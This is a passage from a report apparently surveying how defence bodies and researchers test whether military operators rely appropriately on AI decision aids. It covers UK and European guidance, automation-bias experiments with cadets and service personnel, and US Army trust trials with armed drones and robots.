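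Officials base this decision on residual risk, the risk that remains if the safeguards work as intended. That is a large assumption when the safeguard is a person. Suppose an aid's wrong labels could lead to fratricide, and the project lists the operator's check as a safeguard. If officials assume the check works, the risk rating falls and a more junior body can approve the system.

Helmer and colleagues report that many military systems depend on a person to fix the machine's errors, but that testers generally do not check effectively whether people do so. Testers also often fail to account for people who overrule the machine when it is correct. Before 2003, the US Army likewise assumed that Patriot's crews would fix the system's errors.

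JSP 936 requires that confidence in a system match the reliance placed on it, and that the officials who own the risk judge whether the evidence is adequate. Those officials could refuse to count the operator's check as a safeguard until testers had measured it, but the MOD gives them no scale for judging adequacy.

Each major part of the Ministry of Defence (MOD) must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer to make sure that projects have proper ethical assurance. All have now nominated one, according to the MOD's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025). Each part's executive board must also send the Second Permanent Under Secretary a yearly statement of ethical assurance, backed by auditable evidence.

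Most of the guidance on how officials apply these rules is not public. *Supporting Resources*, a guide made with the ministry's research laboratory, describes Part 2 of JSP 936 as a toolkit for assessing ethical risk that is not available to the general public. Part 2 may explain how to count an operator's check as a safeguard, but outsiders cannot confirm this. The MOD promised to review JSP 936 at least every two years, so a review of the November 2024 version was due by November 2026.

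A handbook from the MOD's Defence AI Centre gives suppliers more practical help. According to *AI and Defence*, by the lawyer Tom Whittaker, it contains templates for recording a model's purpose, performance and limits, and separate ones for the whole system. It also encourages projects to include users alongside business and technical staff, so that testing covers both operational and technical aspects.

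JSP 936 is still not easy to apply, even with these aids. Cockburn and Farrow's *AI Assurance in UK Defence* (2026) identified eight areas of difficulty, including the adequacy of evidence and the interaction between people and AI. It concluded that the directive was a foundation that still needed better methods, guidance and organizational skills. The MOD had already called JSP 936 an "ideal end state" and told teams that could not yet comply to understand the risk and plan how they would comply.

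### The European Defence Agency's white paper

The European Defence Agency helps European Union governments cooperate on military projects. Specialists from arms companies, defense ministries and universities wrote its white paper, *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025). They offer it as "food for thought", and it is not binding. The EU's AI Act sets no binding rules here either, because it excludes military uses.

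The white paper divides testing into six phases:

1. defining requirements
2. acquiring data and training the model
3. testing in simulated or controlled conditions
4. field testing and live exercises
5. improving the system from the results
6. final validation before deployment

The stated objectives for these phases concern the AI and the system, not whether operators make good decisions with it. A team could follow all six and still not know how many wrong labels its crews accept.

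A separate chapter on human factors is more useful here. It warns against relying solely on people as the last defense when technology fails, which it says designers often do. It recommends modeling what happens when the person is tired, bored, on a break or incapacitated, or when a communications link fails.

The European Defence Agency also suggests criteria for judging a team of people and machines. Observability is the ability of each to understand the other, predictability is the ability to anticipate the other's behavior, and directability is the ability to influence it. Trust appears only as an example under predictability. The chapter stresses the need to define how to measure these qualities but provides no scale or method. Its 18 human-factors requirements include one that every AI system should provide all three qualities, along with explainability, but do not specify how much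 of each is enough. (A separate annex, the European Defence Agency's *Human Factors Case Study Annex* (2025), works through the case of a drone with an autonomous weapon.)

The white paper proposes computer models that predict how human-machine teams will perform, because testing and certifying teams for every kind of operation would take too long. Helmer and colleagues estimate that testers can get at best tens of participants for most systems, while tests of AI often use enormous numbers of cases. But they conclude that nobody yet has a validated way to simulate such teams. Validating a model would require data on how real operators behave, including when the aid is wrong, so the model could not replace human trials at first.

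Fast updates make testing even harder. In one example from the European Defence Agency's white paper, an enemy covers its anti-aircraft missile batteries with vegetation overnight, and the AI on a fighter aircraft no longer detects them. Engineers have to retrain the model before the next mission. Repeating the full test cycle might take too long, so the white paper calls for new approaches that balance safety against mission needs.

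JSP 936 would require users to take part in testing the retrained model, which is hard to arrange in one night. A short test could show batteries with and without camouflage to a few pilots and record when they accept the absence of an alert from the model. This would be better than no test, though it would not show how the model's other errors had changed.

### NATO and the Seoul summit

JSP 936 reports that NATO's Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board was developing a certification standard for responsible AI in late 2024, and that the MOD planned to use the results in later versions of its own rules. The standard's value for trust calibration would depend on whether it covered the crew as well as the software. Allies can share test results on a model fairly easily, but results on one country's crews may not hold for another's because training and procedures differ.

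Governments discussed testing at a summit on responsible military AI in Seoul in September 2024. The passage on testing in the summit's Blueprint for Action commits states to further discussion of measures such as "rigorous testing and evaluation (T&E) protocols", but not to a particular test.

Helmer and colleagues led a session there on testing AI together with its users. Boardman, from the British defense laboratory, argued that a test has to include the users' training and their understanding of the system. Testers should repeat the test when conditions change, in the theater of war if necessary. Adam Hepworth, an Australian Army officer, argued that traditional rules, which often prescribe inputs, may not suit AI and that governance should focus on outcomes. His remarks are not Australian policy, but they support measuring what crews do, such as how many wrong targets they attack, rather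 than inputs such as their hours in class.

The organizers also asked the audience what human-centered testing of military AI consists of. More than half agreed that it includes testing systems with human operators in realistic conditions before use, but more people disagreed than agreed that it includes measuring human performance. Only a fifth of the audience worked mainly on testing, and the published results don't include vote counts or reasons, so some people may have misread the question. Still, the answers suggest that people can easily support including an operator in a test without wanting to measure the operator's performance.

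### Twenty-two practices from an unofficial dialogue

In 2024 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington research institute, published *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices*. It summarizes a fairly detailed list of test practices that American, Indian, European and Chinese experts agreed on after nearly two years of discussion. The discussions were a track 2 dialogue, in which academics and former officials took part without representing their governments, so the practices do not bind any military.

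The 22 practices include testing in conditions as close as possible to real operations, identifying catastrophic errors in advance, and giving special attention to systems that use language models. Only one directly concerns human-machine teaming. It recommends making such teaming an integral part of test design but gives no measure of trust or reliance.

Governments should also publish parts of their approach to testing and consider standards for investigating serious incidents with military AI. Both would help outsiders judge operators' reliance on decision aids. If militaries published comparable investigations, testers could learn which of an aid's errors crews accept in combat and include similar ones in trials.

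### Can a project fail to meet a principle?

There is a good case for broad principles, because a rule that gives operators ten seconds to check each label may suit an image-recognition aid but would make little sense for a program that proposes a week-long campaign. Detailed rules also leave gaps. The US manual has more detail than JSP 936 on what testers should observe in users, but it covers fewer kinds of AI.

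The main objection is that some principles are too vague for anyone to show that a project has broken them. The European Defence Agency makes this complaint about AI ethics, where it counts around 80 papers that list desirable attributes. It finds that such lists do not help developers make a value measurable or decide what to do when two values conflict. Its own list of human-factors requirements has much the same weakness. A supplier told to provide "observability" could add a screen of explanations and declare the requirement met, even if the screen led crews to accept more wrong labels.

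Vague requirements also make contracts hard to write. JSP 936 requires users to monitor AI performance "at an appropriate rate", and CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026) finds that this requirement does not yet translate into concrete contract terms. A contract could instead limit how many injected errors a crew may miss each month.

A project can even meet every procedural requirement without learning how its system will behave in service. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) identified this danger after reviewing 240 test practices for *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*. Their subject was agentic AI, which pursues goals over many steps and can choose its own tools and sources. They listed human supervision among the assumptions that such systems weaken, but did not assess how to test it. Doing so would have required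 studies of human subjects, which their collection of test practices did not include, and a stable measure of the AI's performance against which to judge reliance.

They make one practical suggestion, which is that testers should record when and why operators reject a recommendation. A high approval rate is ambiguous, because operators approve more recommendations when a system improves but also when approval becomes routine. To measure how well operators tell right recommendations from wrong ones, testers would also have to establish which of the rejected recommendations were wrong.

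Richard and colleagues favor narrow claims that evidence can support over broad claims about a whole system. The same approach would work for operators' reliance on an aid. A project could test whether crews with standard training overrule at least 80% of the aid's wrong labels under jamming and at most 5% of its right ones, whereas the claim that "operators trust the aid appropriately" is almost impossible to disprove.

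JSP 936 already requires every project to write acceptance criteria, and these could include a claim about operators' reliance on the aid. The MOD would only need to require at least one such criterion.

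## Experiments on when people follow a military decision aid

Experiments let researchers decide in advance which of an aid's outputs will be wrong, vary what they tell participants about the aid, and check every answer against the truth. Several teams have recently run such experiments with cadets, trainee officers and serving military personnel. Participants deferred to the aid less than critics of military AI tend to predict, and sometimes resisted it. But most of the experiments measured how willing people are to take an aid's advice, and provide much less evidence about whether they can tell good advice from bad.

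### Separating skill from willingness to shoot

A soldier who hits more enemies after getting a new aid may have become better at recognizing them, or may just be shooting more at friends and enemies alike. Signal detection theory can separate these explanations, as it did for the two radar crews. Here H is the share of enemies the soldier shoots at, and F is the share of friends. A higher d′ means the soldier tells them apart better, and a lower response bias (c) means the soldier is more ready to shoot.

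Wang, Jamieson and Hollands applied this method in *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System* (2009). Their 24 participants identified targets in a simulation, with and without an aid that queried each target's transponder. The aid labeled a target "unknown" if it got no reply, so an unknown target could be an enemy or a friend with a broken transponder. The crew of the *Gettysburg* faced the same ambiguity. The researchers varied the aid's reliability and told half the participants how reliable it was.

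In theory, there is a best response bias for each level of reliability. If p is the chance that an unknown target is hostile, and shooting a friend is k times as bad as missing an enemy, the best bias is:

c = ln[k(1 − p)/p] / d′

Suppose 80 of 100 unknown targets are hostile, and two soldiers are equally good at telling hostile targets from non-hostile ones (d′ = 1.5). One shoots as if half the targets were hostile. The other takes the 80% into account and treats shooting a non-hostile target as just as bad as failing to shoot a hostile one.

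| | Enemies missed (of 80) | Friends shot (of 20) | All mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the 80% (c = 0) | 18 | 5 | 23 |
| Uses the 80% (c = −0.92) | 4 | 11 | 15 |

The second soldier makes fewer mistakes but shoots more than twice as many friendly troops. An army that considers fratricide four times as bad as a missed enemy would prefer the first soldier's results. So a tester can't call a soldier's bias too high or too low without first deciding how bad each kind of mistake is.

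Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring how much each person's bias changed between conditions. If d′ stays the same, k adds the same amount to c in every condition, so it cancels out when a tester subtracts one condition's c from another's. Participants who knew the aid's reliability adjusted their bias to it more appropriately than those who did not.

That is a good reason to tell crews how reliable an aid is, although they can't tell from its reliability which of the unknown targets are friends.

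### Nine thousand civilians and 236 cadets

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, ran a much larger experiment, with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft as their own military's or an enemy's from the shape of its wings and tail. They then usually received advice, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers described some advisers as extensively tested and others as still in testing. They also added errors at random, so that about half of the advice was wrong.

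People with the least background in AI had a 20% chance of changing their answer after advice from the algorithm. The chance rose to 25% for people with a moderate background and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn see this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it. In their view, complete beginners avoid AI, people with a little knowledge rely on it too much, and experts come closest to balancing the two.

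The curve doesn't show over-reliance, because it counts changes toward right and wrong advice alike. A separate result gives better evidence of how well people told good advice from bad. Among participants who had done poorly in practice, those with more background in AI used the algorithm's advice more accurately. About half of the changes made by those with the least background were improvements, compared with nearly 70% for those with the most. However, few people had that much background, and only 25 of the 9,000 answered both quiz questions about AI correctly.

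The participants were also bad at the task. In practice rounds without time pressure, they identified 53% of the aircraft correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. A person who is guessing loses nothing by accepting advice, so it seems unfair to call that automation bias. Trained operators would lose much more by abandoning their own judgment.

To test people closer to real operators, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the experiment in 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy for future officers. They compared the cadets with 702 participants from the original survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The cadets got 77% of the practice aircraft right, while the civilians got 52% right.

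The cadets were also less likely to follow bad advice. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the aircraft against a guide, the estimated chance of following wrong AI advice was 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians. These estimates adjust for practice scores, age, sex, and attitudes to and background in AI. (The paper also gives rates of 3.9% and 9.0%, which appear to be lower because they include rounds in which the advice was right.)

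Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin suggest military education and training in AI may explain the difference, but do not claim to have proved it. The comparison has other weaknesses. The civilians took the survey in 2022, before ChatGPT made AI advice familiar, and came from nine countries. Fewer than half of the invited cadets took part, and the volunteers may have been unusually conscientious.

The paper's finding on correct advice is doubtful. It reports that cadets and civilians rejected correct advice about equally often, in 44% and 45% of trials, and concludes that training had not made the cadets less reluctant to take it. But the cadets' figure is based on 516 trials, which is about the number of all their easy rounds with AI advice, and the advice was correct in only roughly half of those, or 258. The 229 rejections the paper counts would therefore mean that cadets turned down almost nine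 in ten correct recommendations. More probably, most of them had already given the right answer and had nothing to change.

Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested. The description made almost no difference to the civilians in the comparison group. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin consider the cadets better calibrated, and the cadets did respond sensibly to what they knew. But the advisers described as extensively tested were wrong as often as the others, so the cadets were relying on a description that had no bearing on accuracy in this experiment.

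This matters to test agencies because their approval gives crews a similar description of an aid. Crews will probably rely more on an aid that has passed its tests, and well-trained crews may do so most. If an agency approves a poor aid, the approval could make the crews' mistakes worse.

The experiment is better suited to comparing groups than to judging individuals, because each cadet received an average of only about one wrong AI recommendation in the easy rounds. A test agency could use the same design to compare two training courses, but it could not certify a particular operator from so few wrong recommendations.

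### Australian trainees who ignored the labels

*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?* (Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, 2024) tested an on-screen object-labelling aid with 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy. Each trainee watched twelve video clips of about 20 seconds while controlling a simulated remote weapon with a mouse. In each clip, a stranger carrying a gun, a camera or a phone approached or walked past a friendly soldier. The trainees could fire only after positively identifying hostile intent.

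The researchers prepared versions of each scene with correct labels, incorrect labels and no labels. The labels had no statistically significant effect on whether trainees decided correctly. Dobos and colleagues suggest that the trainees relied on what they could see for themselves. The briefing had also warned them that labels could be wrong, which may have led some to ignore the labels altogether.

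The trainees sometimes misjudged what they saw. Dobos and colleagues published the coefficients of their statistical model, which can be converted into probabilities if the model is an ordinary logistic one. On that assumption, in the sharper version of one set of clips, trainees made the right decision about 93% of the time when the stranger carried a rifle, but wrongly shot about 71% of the strangers who carried a camera. Correct labels could have prevented many of those mistakes.

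Still, ignoring the labels was not a bad strategy in this experiment, because right and wrong labels were equally common, though the trainees did not know this. Researchers would have to repeat the experiment with labels that are nearly always right to find out whether trainees would also ignore a good aid.

The result also doesn't rule out a moderate effect. Within the margin of error, correct labels could raise a 50% success rate on the same clips to about 60% or lower it to about 40%. A test agency can still use the comparison with unlabeled clips to check whether an aid changes decisions at all.

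### Israeli personnel and a replica targeting aid

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky, is the largest of the recent military studies. They built a replica of an AI system used in targeting and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. "Traditional" Decision-Making in Targeting Processes* describes the plan to have participants assess intelligence from either AI or human analysts, to see whether they deferred more to the AI.

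*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) reports that participants were more willing to approve strikes based on information from human intelligence officers than from an algorithm, especially if many civilians were likely to be harmed. Shereshevsky and his colleagues saw no evidence of automation bias. The abstract, reproduced in *AI for Military Support* (Schneier, 2026), describes "strong evidence of algorithmic aversion", meaning reluctance to follow an algorithm.

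This is good evidence against the idea that soldiers automatically prefer a machine's judgment to a person's, but weaker evidence that they would catch the machine's mistakes. Suppose officers approve 70% of the strikes that human analysts recommend and 60% of those that an AI recommends. They are averse to the AI, but if they approve its good and bad recommendations at the same 60% rate, they are not distinguishing between them.

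Shereshevsky cautions that this is a single study with clear limits. But its finding about civilian harm is useful to testers because it suggests that reliance changes with the stakes. A crew that readily accepts an aid's advice about an isolated vehicle may hesitate over the same advice about an apartment building, so a trial that uses only simple targets could mislead testers about how the crew will behave in a city.

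Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges using a conjoint experiment, which varies several features of a described system at once to see which ones affect people's answers. Officers reported more trust in AI for strategic decisions when its purpose was non-lethal, it was more precise, a person kept some control over it, and there was international oversight. The survey measured attitudes, so it can help testers choose which conditions to vary but cannot show what officers would do when an aid is wrong.

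### Explanations and confidence displays

In the Israeli experiments, giving participants more detail about the intelligence removed the gap between AI and human sources. According to the abstract, explanations also led to "more thoughtful evaluations". But greater acceptance is an improvement only if the extra strikes people approve are justified.

In *The Role of Trust in Automation Reliance* (2003), Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues had American students look for camouflaged soldiers in pictures of terrain with the help of an automated aid. After seeing the aid make mistakes, students distrusted even reliable versions of it unless they had been told why it might err. The explanation increased trust and reliance, even when they were unwarranted. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal, Wu and colleagues also found that in civilian tasks, explanations made people more likely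 to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct.

Confidence displays have a better chance of helping operators tell correct outputs from incorrect ones, because they can show which outputs to doubt. In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids by Presenting Dynamic System Confidence Information* (2006), McGuirl and Sarter tested 30 instructor pilots in a flight simulator with an aid for handling ice on the aircraft. Half the pilots knew only the aid's overall reliability, and the other half saw its confidence change during the flight. The second group had fewer stalls caused by ice and was more likely to reverse an initial response that was not working.

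A display like this helps only if the aid is less confident when it is wrong. Suppose an aid gets 90 of 100 labels right. It is confident about 80 labels, of which 2 are wrong, and unsure about 20, of which 8 are wrong. An operator who checks just the 20 doubtful labels can catch up to 8 of the 10 errors. If the errors were spread evenly across all 100 labels, the same checks would catch about 2. Engineers don't need operators to measure how well an aid's confidence matches its accuracy, and they should do so before a crew gets the display.

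More information also takes time to read. In *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*, Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan describe early results from military personnel who matched missiles to missions using two displays. The users found that a display of detailed data created too much work, while a simpler graphical display, with an algorithm that narrowed the options, gave them too little detail to understand the problem fully. Tests of explanations need realistic time pressure, since people may not read them in a busy battle.

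### What the results can tell testers about a real crew

| Experiment | Participants | How often the advice was wrong | Most useful for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horowitz and Kahn | 9,000 adults in nine countries | About half the time | Comparing people with different backgrounds in AI |
| Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin | 236 cadets and 702 civilians | About half the time | Comparing trained and untrained groups |
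| Dobos and colleagues | 81 trainee officers | On half of the labeled clips | Checking whether labels change decisions |
| *Black Box Warfare* | 2,015 Israeli military personnel | No rate in the abstract | Comparing reliance on AI and human sources |

No one's life depended on the answers in any of these experiments. The West Point cadets received a small amount of course credit for completing the survey, however well they did. A real operator may be more careful because a mistake could kill someone, or less careful because of exhaustion and fear. These experiments can't show which effect is stronger.

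The experiments also differ from field use in their high error rates. Making half of the advice wrong lets researchers record many mistakes in a short trial, but no military would knowingly field an aid that bad. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varies. If so, experiments with frequent errors may underestimate how often crews would follow a good aid's rare mistakes. Making the injected errors rarer would require much longer trials.

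The aircraft experiments also did not measure errors of omission, because participants who received no advice could not change their answer. An air-defense test could measure these errors if the aid gave no alert for some incoming missiles. An adviser built on a language model would need further tests because it could produce fluent arguments for a wrong recommendation, whereas the aids in the aircraft and shooting experiments gave only short identifications.

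Finally, most of these tasks presented one decision at a time, while real operators often have several things to watch. In a simulation by Cummings and colleagues, operators supervised Tomahawk cruise missiles that they could redirect in flight. They performed significantly worse and understood the situation less well with 16 missiles than with 8 or 12, whether new targets appeared quickly or slowly. A trial with only eight missiles would not have revealed this problem. The simulation did not measure how often operators accepted wrong advice, but overloaded operators have less time to check it.

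## US Army trials of soldiers' trust in armed drones and robots

In 2023 and 2024, a US Army laboratory studied soldiers who trained with real armed drones and four-legged robots, in settings that ranged from a table-top war game to live fire. Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues (2025) describe in *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems* how they surveyed and recorded 114 soldiers. These trials came much closer to field conditions than the on-screen experiments with cadets and trainee officers. But the team has so far published mainly its methods and an analysis of its questionnaire. It has not published trust scores for each event, or figures on how often soldiers relied on a weapon when they should not have.

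### The Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation

The trials were part of the work of the Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation (CaTE), which the Pentagon's research and engineering office set up in 2023 with Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. At the time there were "no established standards for testing and measuring calibrated trust in AI systems", according to the university's *SEI and DOD Center To Ensure Trustworthiness in AI Systems*. CaTE's job was to develop them.

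The Pentagon allotted about $20 million to the Center as a pilot, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon to launch pilot focused on ‘calibrated trust’ in AI*. Kimberly Sablon, the official in charge, said the money would last through fiscal year 2024 and hoped to sustain the work in the 2025 budget. Sablon's slides, *Secure, Robust and Scalable AI/Autonomy*, posted in June 2025, listed the Center among efforts the Pentagon would support and expand "as funding allows". No later budget figure appears to be public, so it is unclear how much money the Center still has. Mezzacappa and her colleagues left the full interpretation of the soldier data to "future funding".

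The Center's main public product for testers is a guidebook on lethal autonomous weapons that use machine learning. Mellinger, Brooks, Fairfax and Justice published it in April 2025, according to a third party's research note, *CaTE guidebook publication details and scope* (2026). The guidebook covers development and testing, including both the system's trustworthiness and the operator's trust.

The Center defines calibrated trust as a process that aims for people to trust a machine as much as its strengths and weaknesses warrant, so a tester who follows this definition will tend to use a questionnaire. The Pentagon's AI office defines it as reliance that matches the system's performance, and a tester will need a log of what operators did to measure that.

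### How a trust questionnaire works

The most popular trust scale comes from a 2000 paper by Jian, Bisantz and Drury. People rate 12 statements from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely). Five express distrust, such as "The system is deceptive" and "I am wary of the system". The other seven include "The system is reliable" and "I can trust the system". Researchers usually reverse the answers to the distrust statements, so that a 2 becomes a 6, and then average all 12.

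To validate a scale, researchers check that it is reliable, meaning that answers to statements about the same quality agree with each other. They also use factor analysis, a statistical method that finds groups of statements whose answers rise and fall together, and check that the groups make sense. The scores should also be related to something outside the scale, such as another measure of trust or people's behavior.

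The Jian scale did poorly on these checks at first. George Mason University's database of human-robot interaction scales lists the scale's original paper as completing 6 of 13 recommended steps. Jian and colleagues did not define trust, report the scale's reliability or test its validity. They tested single words and then turned them into statements, and it is unclear whether they tested the statements.

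In *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025) found in two studies that the scale was a valid and reliable measure of trust across a range of AI applications. They also tested a shorter version, because 12 statements are often too many to be practical. The Army Research Laboratory (2024) reanalyzed earlier data by splitting the statements into two factors instead of treating them as one scale. In *Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'*, Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues (2019) examined whether the scale itself biases answers in a favorable direction. Testers can't simply rewrite the statements to fix such problems, because changing a validated scale can easily undo its validation (*Systematic Review of the Use and Modification*, 2025).

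The Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a nonprofit that does research for the Pentagon's operational test office, developed the Trust of Automated Systems Test (TOAST) as an alternative to existing trust scales. According to a lecture summarized in *Proceedings of the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society 2019 Annual Meeting*, those scales tend to treat machines like people, for example by asking whether a radar is "deceptive".

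Four of TOAST's nine statements are about understanding, such as "I understand the system's limitations", and the other five are about performance, such as "The system performs consistently". By comparing the two scores, a tester can identify operators who expect an aid to work well but don't claim to know when it will fail. Operators may also wrongly believe they understand the aid's limits, so a tester should ask them what those limits are.

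TOAST's developers tested it on military-affiliated people and civilians and found that its scores predicted their scores on related measures. This is useful evidence, but it does not show that people with higher scores will follow an aid more often.

### A test of whether scores predict reliance

Porter and Fealing (2022), in *Predicting Trust in Automated Systems*, looked for that link in an online experiment at IDA. The 294 participants had to sort pictures of full cartridges, which soldiers could use, from empty casings, which had to go back for refilling. They could do this themselves or leave it to an automated system called Helper, which was right 90% of the time for some participants and 60% for others. All participants filled in TOAST three times.

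In the first stage, participants decided item by item whether to let Helper's choice stand. The TOAST scores of those with the poor Helper fell, while the scores of those with the good one stayed about the same. In the next stage, participants had to hand over or keep whole groups of four items, with a penalty for mistakes that ranged from 1 to 100 points. Scores then fell by about the same amount for both versions. So the scores responded to Helper's accuracy but apparently also to how the work was organized. (The change in penalties may have contributed too.)

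Porter and Fealing expected the final TOAST scores to correlate with reliance, but the correlation was −0.03. With 294 people, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.15 to 0.08, so even a modest correlation is unlikely.

But the published correlation uses an unusual measure of reliance, a slope that shows how sharply people switched to manual sorting as the penalty rose. Someone who always used Helper and someone who never used it would both have a slope of zero. The result therefore shows that TOAST did not predict how people responded to higher stakes, but people with higher scores may still have used Helper more often overall.

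The penalties also had a small effect. At each penalty level, between 56% and 69% of participants chose to sort by hand. They could earn a bonus of at most one dollar, and a soldier deciding whether to let a drone attack would probably care more about the consequences of a mistake.

### Six events with soldiers

The Tactical Behavior Research Laboratory at Picatinny Arsenal in New Jersey oversaw the Army trials. Its researchers thought that general questionnaires missed what is distinctive about trusting a weapon in battle, and that most earlier validation data came from civilians or from young service members with little field experience. Most of their own participants were infantry soldiers.

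| Event | Soldiers | What the soldiers did | When they answered trust questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table-top exercise | 13 | Planned attacks with robots that the Army might have in 2030 and 2040 | After each scenario |
| Drone demonstration | 10 | Handled four drone systems and watched them drop munitions | After each demonstration |
| Virtual environment | 26 | Used a simulated armed drone and four-legged robot | After using them |
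| Force-on-force exercise | 18 | Fought other soldiers with simulated munitions | Before and after training, then after platoon and company missions |
| Engineering exercise | 23 | Used a four-legged robot and AI planning software | Before and after training, then after the exercises |
| Live fire | 24 | Dropped training rounds from a drone (18) or fired a robot's gun (6) | Before and after training, then after use |

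In the table-top exercise, a retired general led 13 soldiers through two missions, an attack and the seizure of a foothold. They played each mission without robots, then with four armed robots and five armed drones, and then with twice as many of each. Nobody had used these future weapons, so the answers were based on expectations.

The ten soldiers at the drone demonstration already had long experience with autonomous systems. Over two days they took the drones apart, reassembled them, watched live fire and heard explanations of failures. Such a demonstration could show whether explaining a failure lowers trust or restores it, but only if a second group saw the same failures without the explanations.

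The researchers based the virtual environment on the terrain of the table-top exercise and included mistakes that operators and machines had made in earlier events, which are a good source of realistic errors. They also recorded the soldiers' performance and their reliance on the equipment. This makes the event the most promising of the six for comparing attitudes with behavior, but the researchers have not published that comparison.

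The force-on-force exercise lasted three weeks, by day and night. Eleven of the 18 soldiers belonged to a platoon that trained with an armed drone and took it on missions. Because the platoon answered the questionnaire four times, the researchers could see whether trust changed with training, experience, or both. They also lived alongside soldiers for about a month, put recorders on uniforms and packs, and filmed operators with body cameras. The recordings might capture details that a rating from 1 to 5 would miss, such as an operator taking over from a drone and explaining why to a squadmate.

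The engineering exercise was mainly for engineers to connect new sensors, weapons and vehicles to one network. The 23 soldiers who took part rated the four-legged robot and an AI-enabled mission-planning system. The planning system is the closest in the trials to a pure decision aid, since it gives advice and leaves the action to people.

### The live fire and the three broken drones

The live-fire event had the best design for studying trust calibration. The researchers divided 18 soldiers into three groups and gave each group a drone that performed at a different level. If trust were well calibrated, soldiers with better-performing drones would trust them more.

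The exercise ended when all three drones had broken. The robot also malfunctioned, and only four of its six operators managed to adjust its sights and complete a round of practice. Mezzacappa and colleagues call the loss of the drones an important data point on soldiers' trust. The loss surely affected the soldiers' trust, but it also damages the comparison between the groups, because soldiers who were meant to experience a reliable weapon may instead have remembered one that broke.

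Even without the breakdowns, the groups were small, with six soldiers each if they were equal in size. A comparison of two groups that small has an 80% chance of detecting a real difference only if the difference is about 1.8 standard deviations, which is very large.

The targets were also static, and the soldiers had to drop rounds on them. Such a trial can show whether soldiers trust a drone to fly and hit what they aim at, but not whether they would notice that it had picked out a friendly vehicle. That error is harder to notice than a broken drone because a wrong label can look exactly like a right one.

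An earlier Army trial, held at Fort Carson, Colorado, in 2020, had similar trouble with immature equipment. Crews worked with armed robotic vehicles during live gunnery. Brewer, Baker and colleagues report in *Evaluation of Human-Autonomy Team Trust for Weaponized Robotic Combat Vehicles* that the crews often achieved qualifying scores but had only low to moderate trust. Even after substantial training, soldiers did many tasks by hand. Crews could qualify while leaving much of the automation unused, so their scores were a poor measure of the automation.

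### Four factors, one of them odd

The Picatinny team consulted experienced soldiers at West Point for its own questionnaire. The team asked soldiers to choose between AI and a "battle buddy" for tasks where lives were at risk, such as giving covering fire, guarding a flank or avoiding friendly fire. The questionnaire used ratings from 1 to 5, true-or-false questions and short written answers.

The team then ran a factor analysis on answers from the force-on-force, engineering and virtual events and found four factors:

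- whether the weapon works and follows the mission plan
- whether it is negligent or dangerous
- how it compares with a soldier
- a group of positive questions about trust that counted negatively in the model

The questions most directly about trust did not line up with the rest as expected, which is more worrying than the number of factors or the minus sign. Having several factors is not a fault in itself, since TOAST has two by design. The minus sign may not be a fault either, because the direction of a factor is arbitrary and a researcher can simply reverse a group of questions that all count negatively. Mezzacappa and colleagues concluded that this version may not be a clear measure of trust, and partly blamed confusing questions and double-barreled ones, which ask two things at once. For example, a soldier who thinks a drone is accurate but dangerous has no good answer to "Is the drone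 accurate and safe?"

The sample was probably too small as well. The three events had 67 soldiers in total, enough for only six questions under George Mason's checklist, which specifies ten people per initial question. Repeated answers from the same soldier do not add people to the sample. Mezzacappa named only the factors for function and danger in the March 2025 slides *Human Systems Integration for Human Machine Integrated Formations*.

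In a related set of surveys, soldiers' answers depended heavily on the question. *Soldier Perspectives in AI and Autonomous Systems* (Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reports the views of more than 130 soldiers. In written answers, some wanted at least 90% accuracy in telling friend from foe, and some wanted 100%. But when the researchers asked 22 soldiers how confident an AI would have to be before they acted on its output, the average answers were between 70% and 80%.

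If an AI's confidence figures are accurate, a quarter of the identifications it makes at 75% confidence will be wrong. Soldiers who demand near-perfect identification would presumably not accept that error rate when firing. The two sets of answers don't strictly contradict each other, because the confidence question covered several steps before an attack, and taking a closer look at a target requires less certainty than shooting it. Still, programming either number into a weapon would be unwise. The researchers advise caution because so few soldiers answered, and they acknowledge that their questions didn't separate semi-autonomous from fully autonomous weapons.

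The same soldiers judged the whole weapon, not just its AI. They worried about battery life, weather, weight and lost connections as well as friendly fire. So a low trust score might come from a soldier who thinks the target recognition is excellent but the battery is terrible, and complaints about those two parts should go to different engineers.

### Attitudes, behavior and causes

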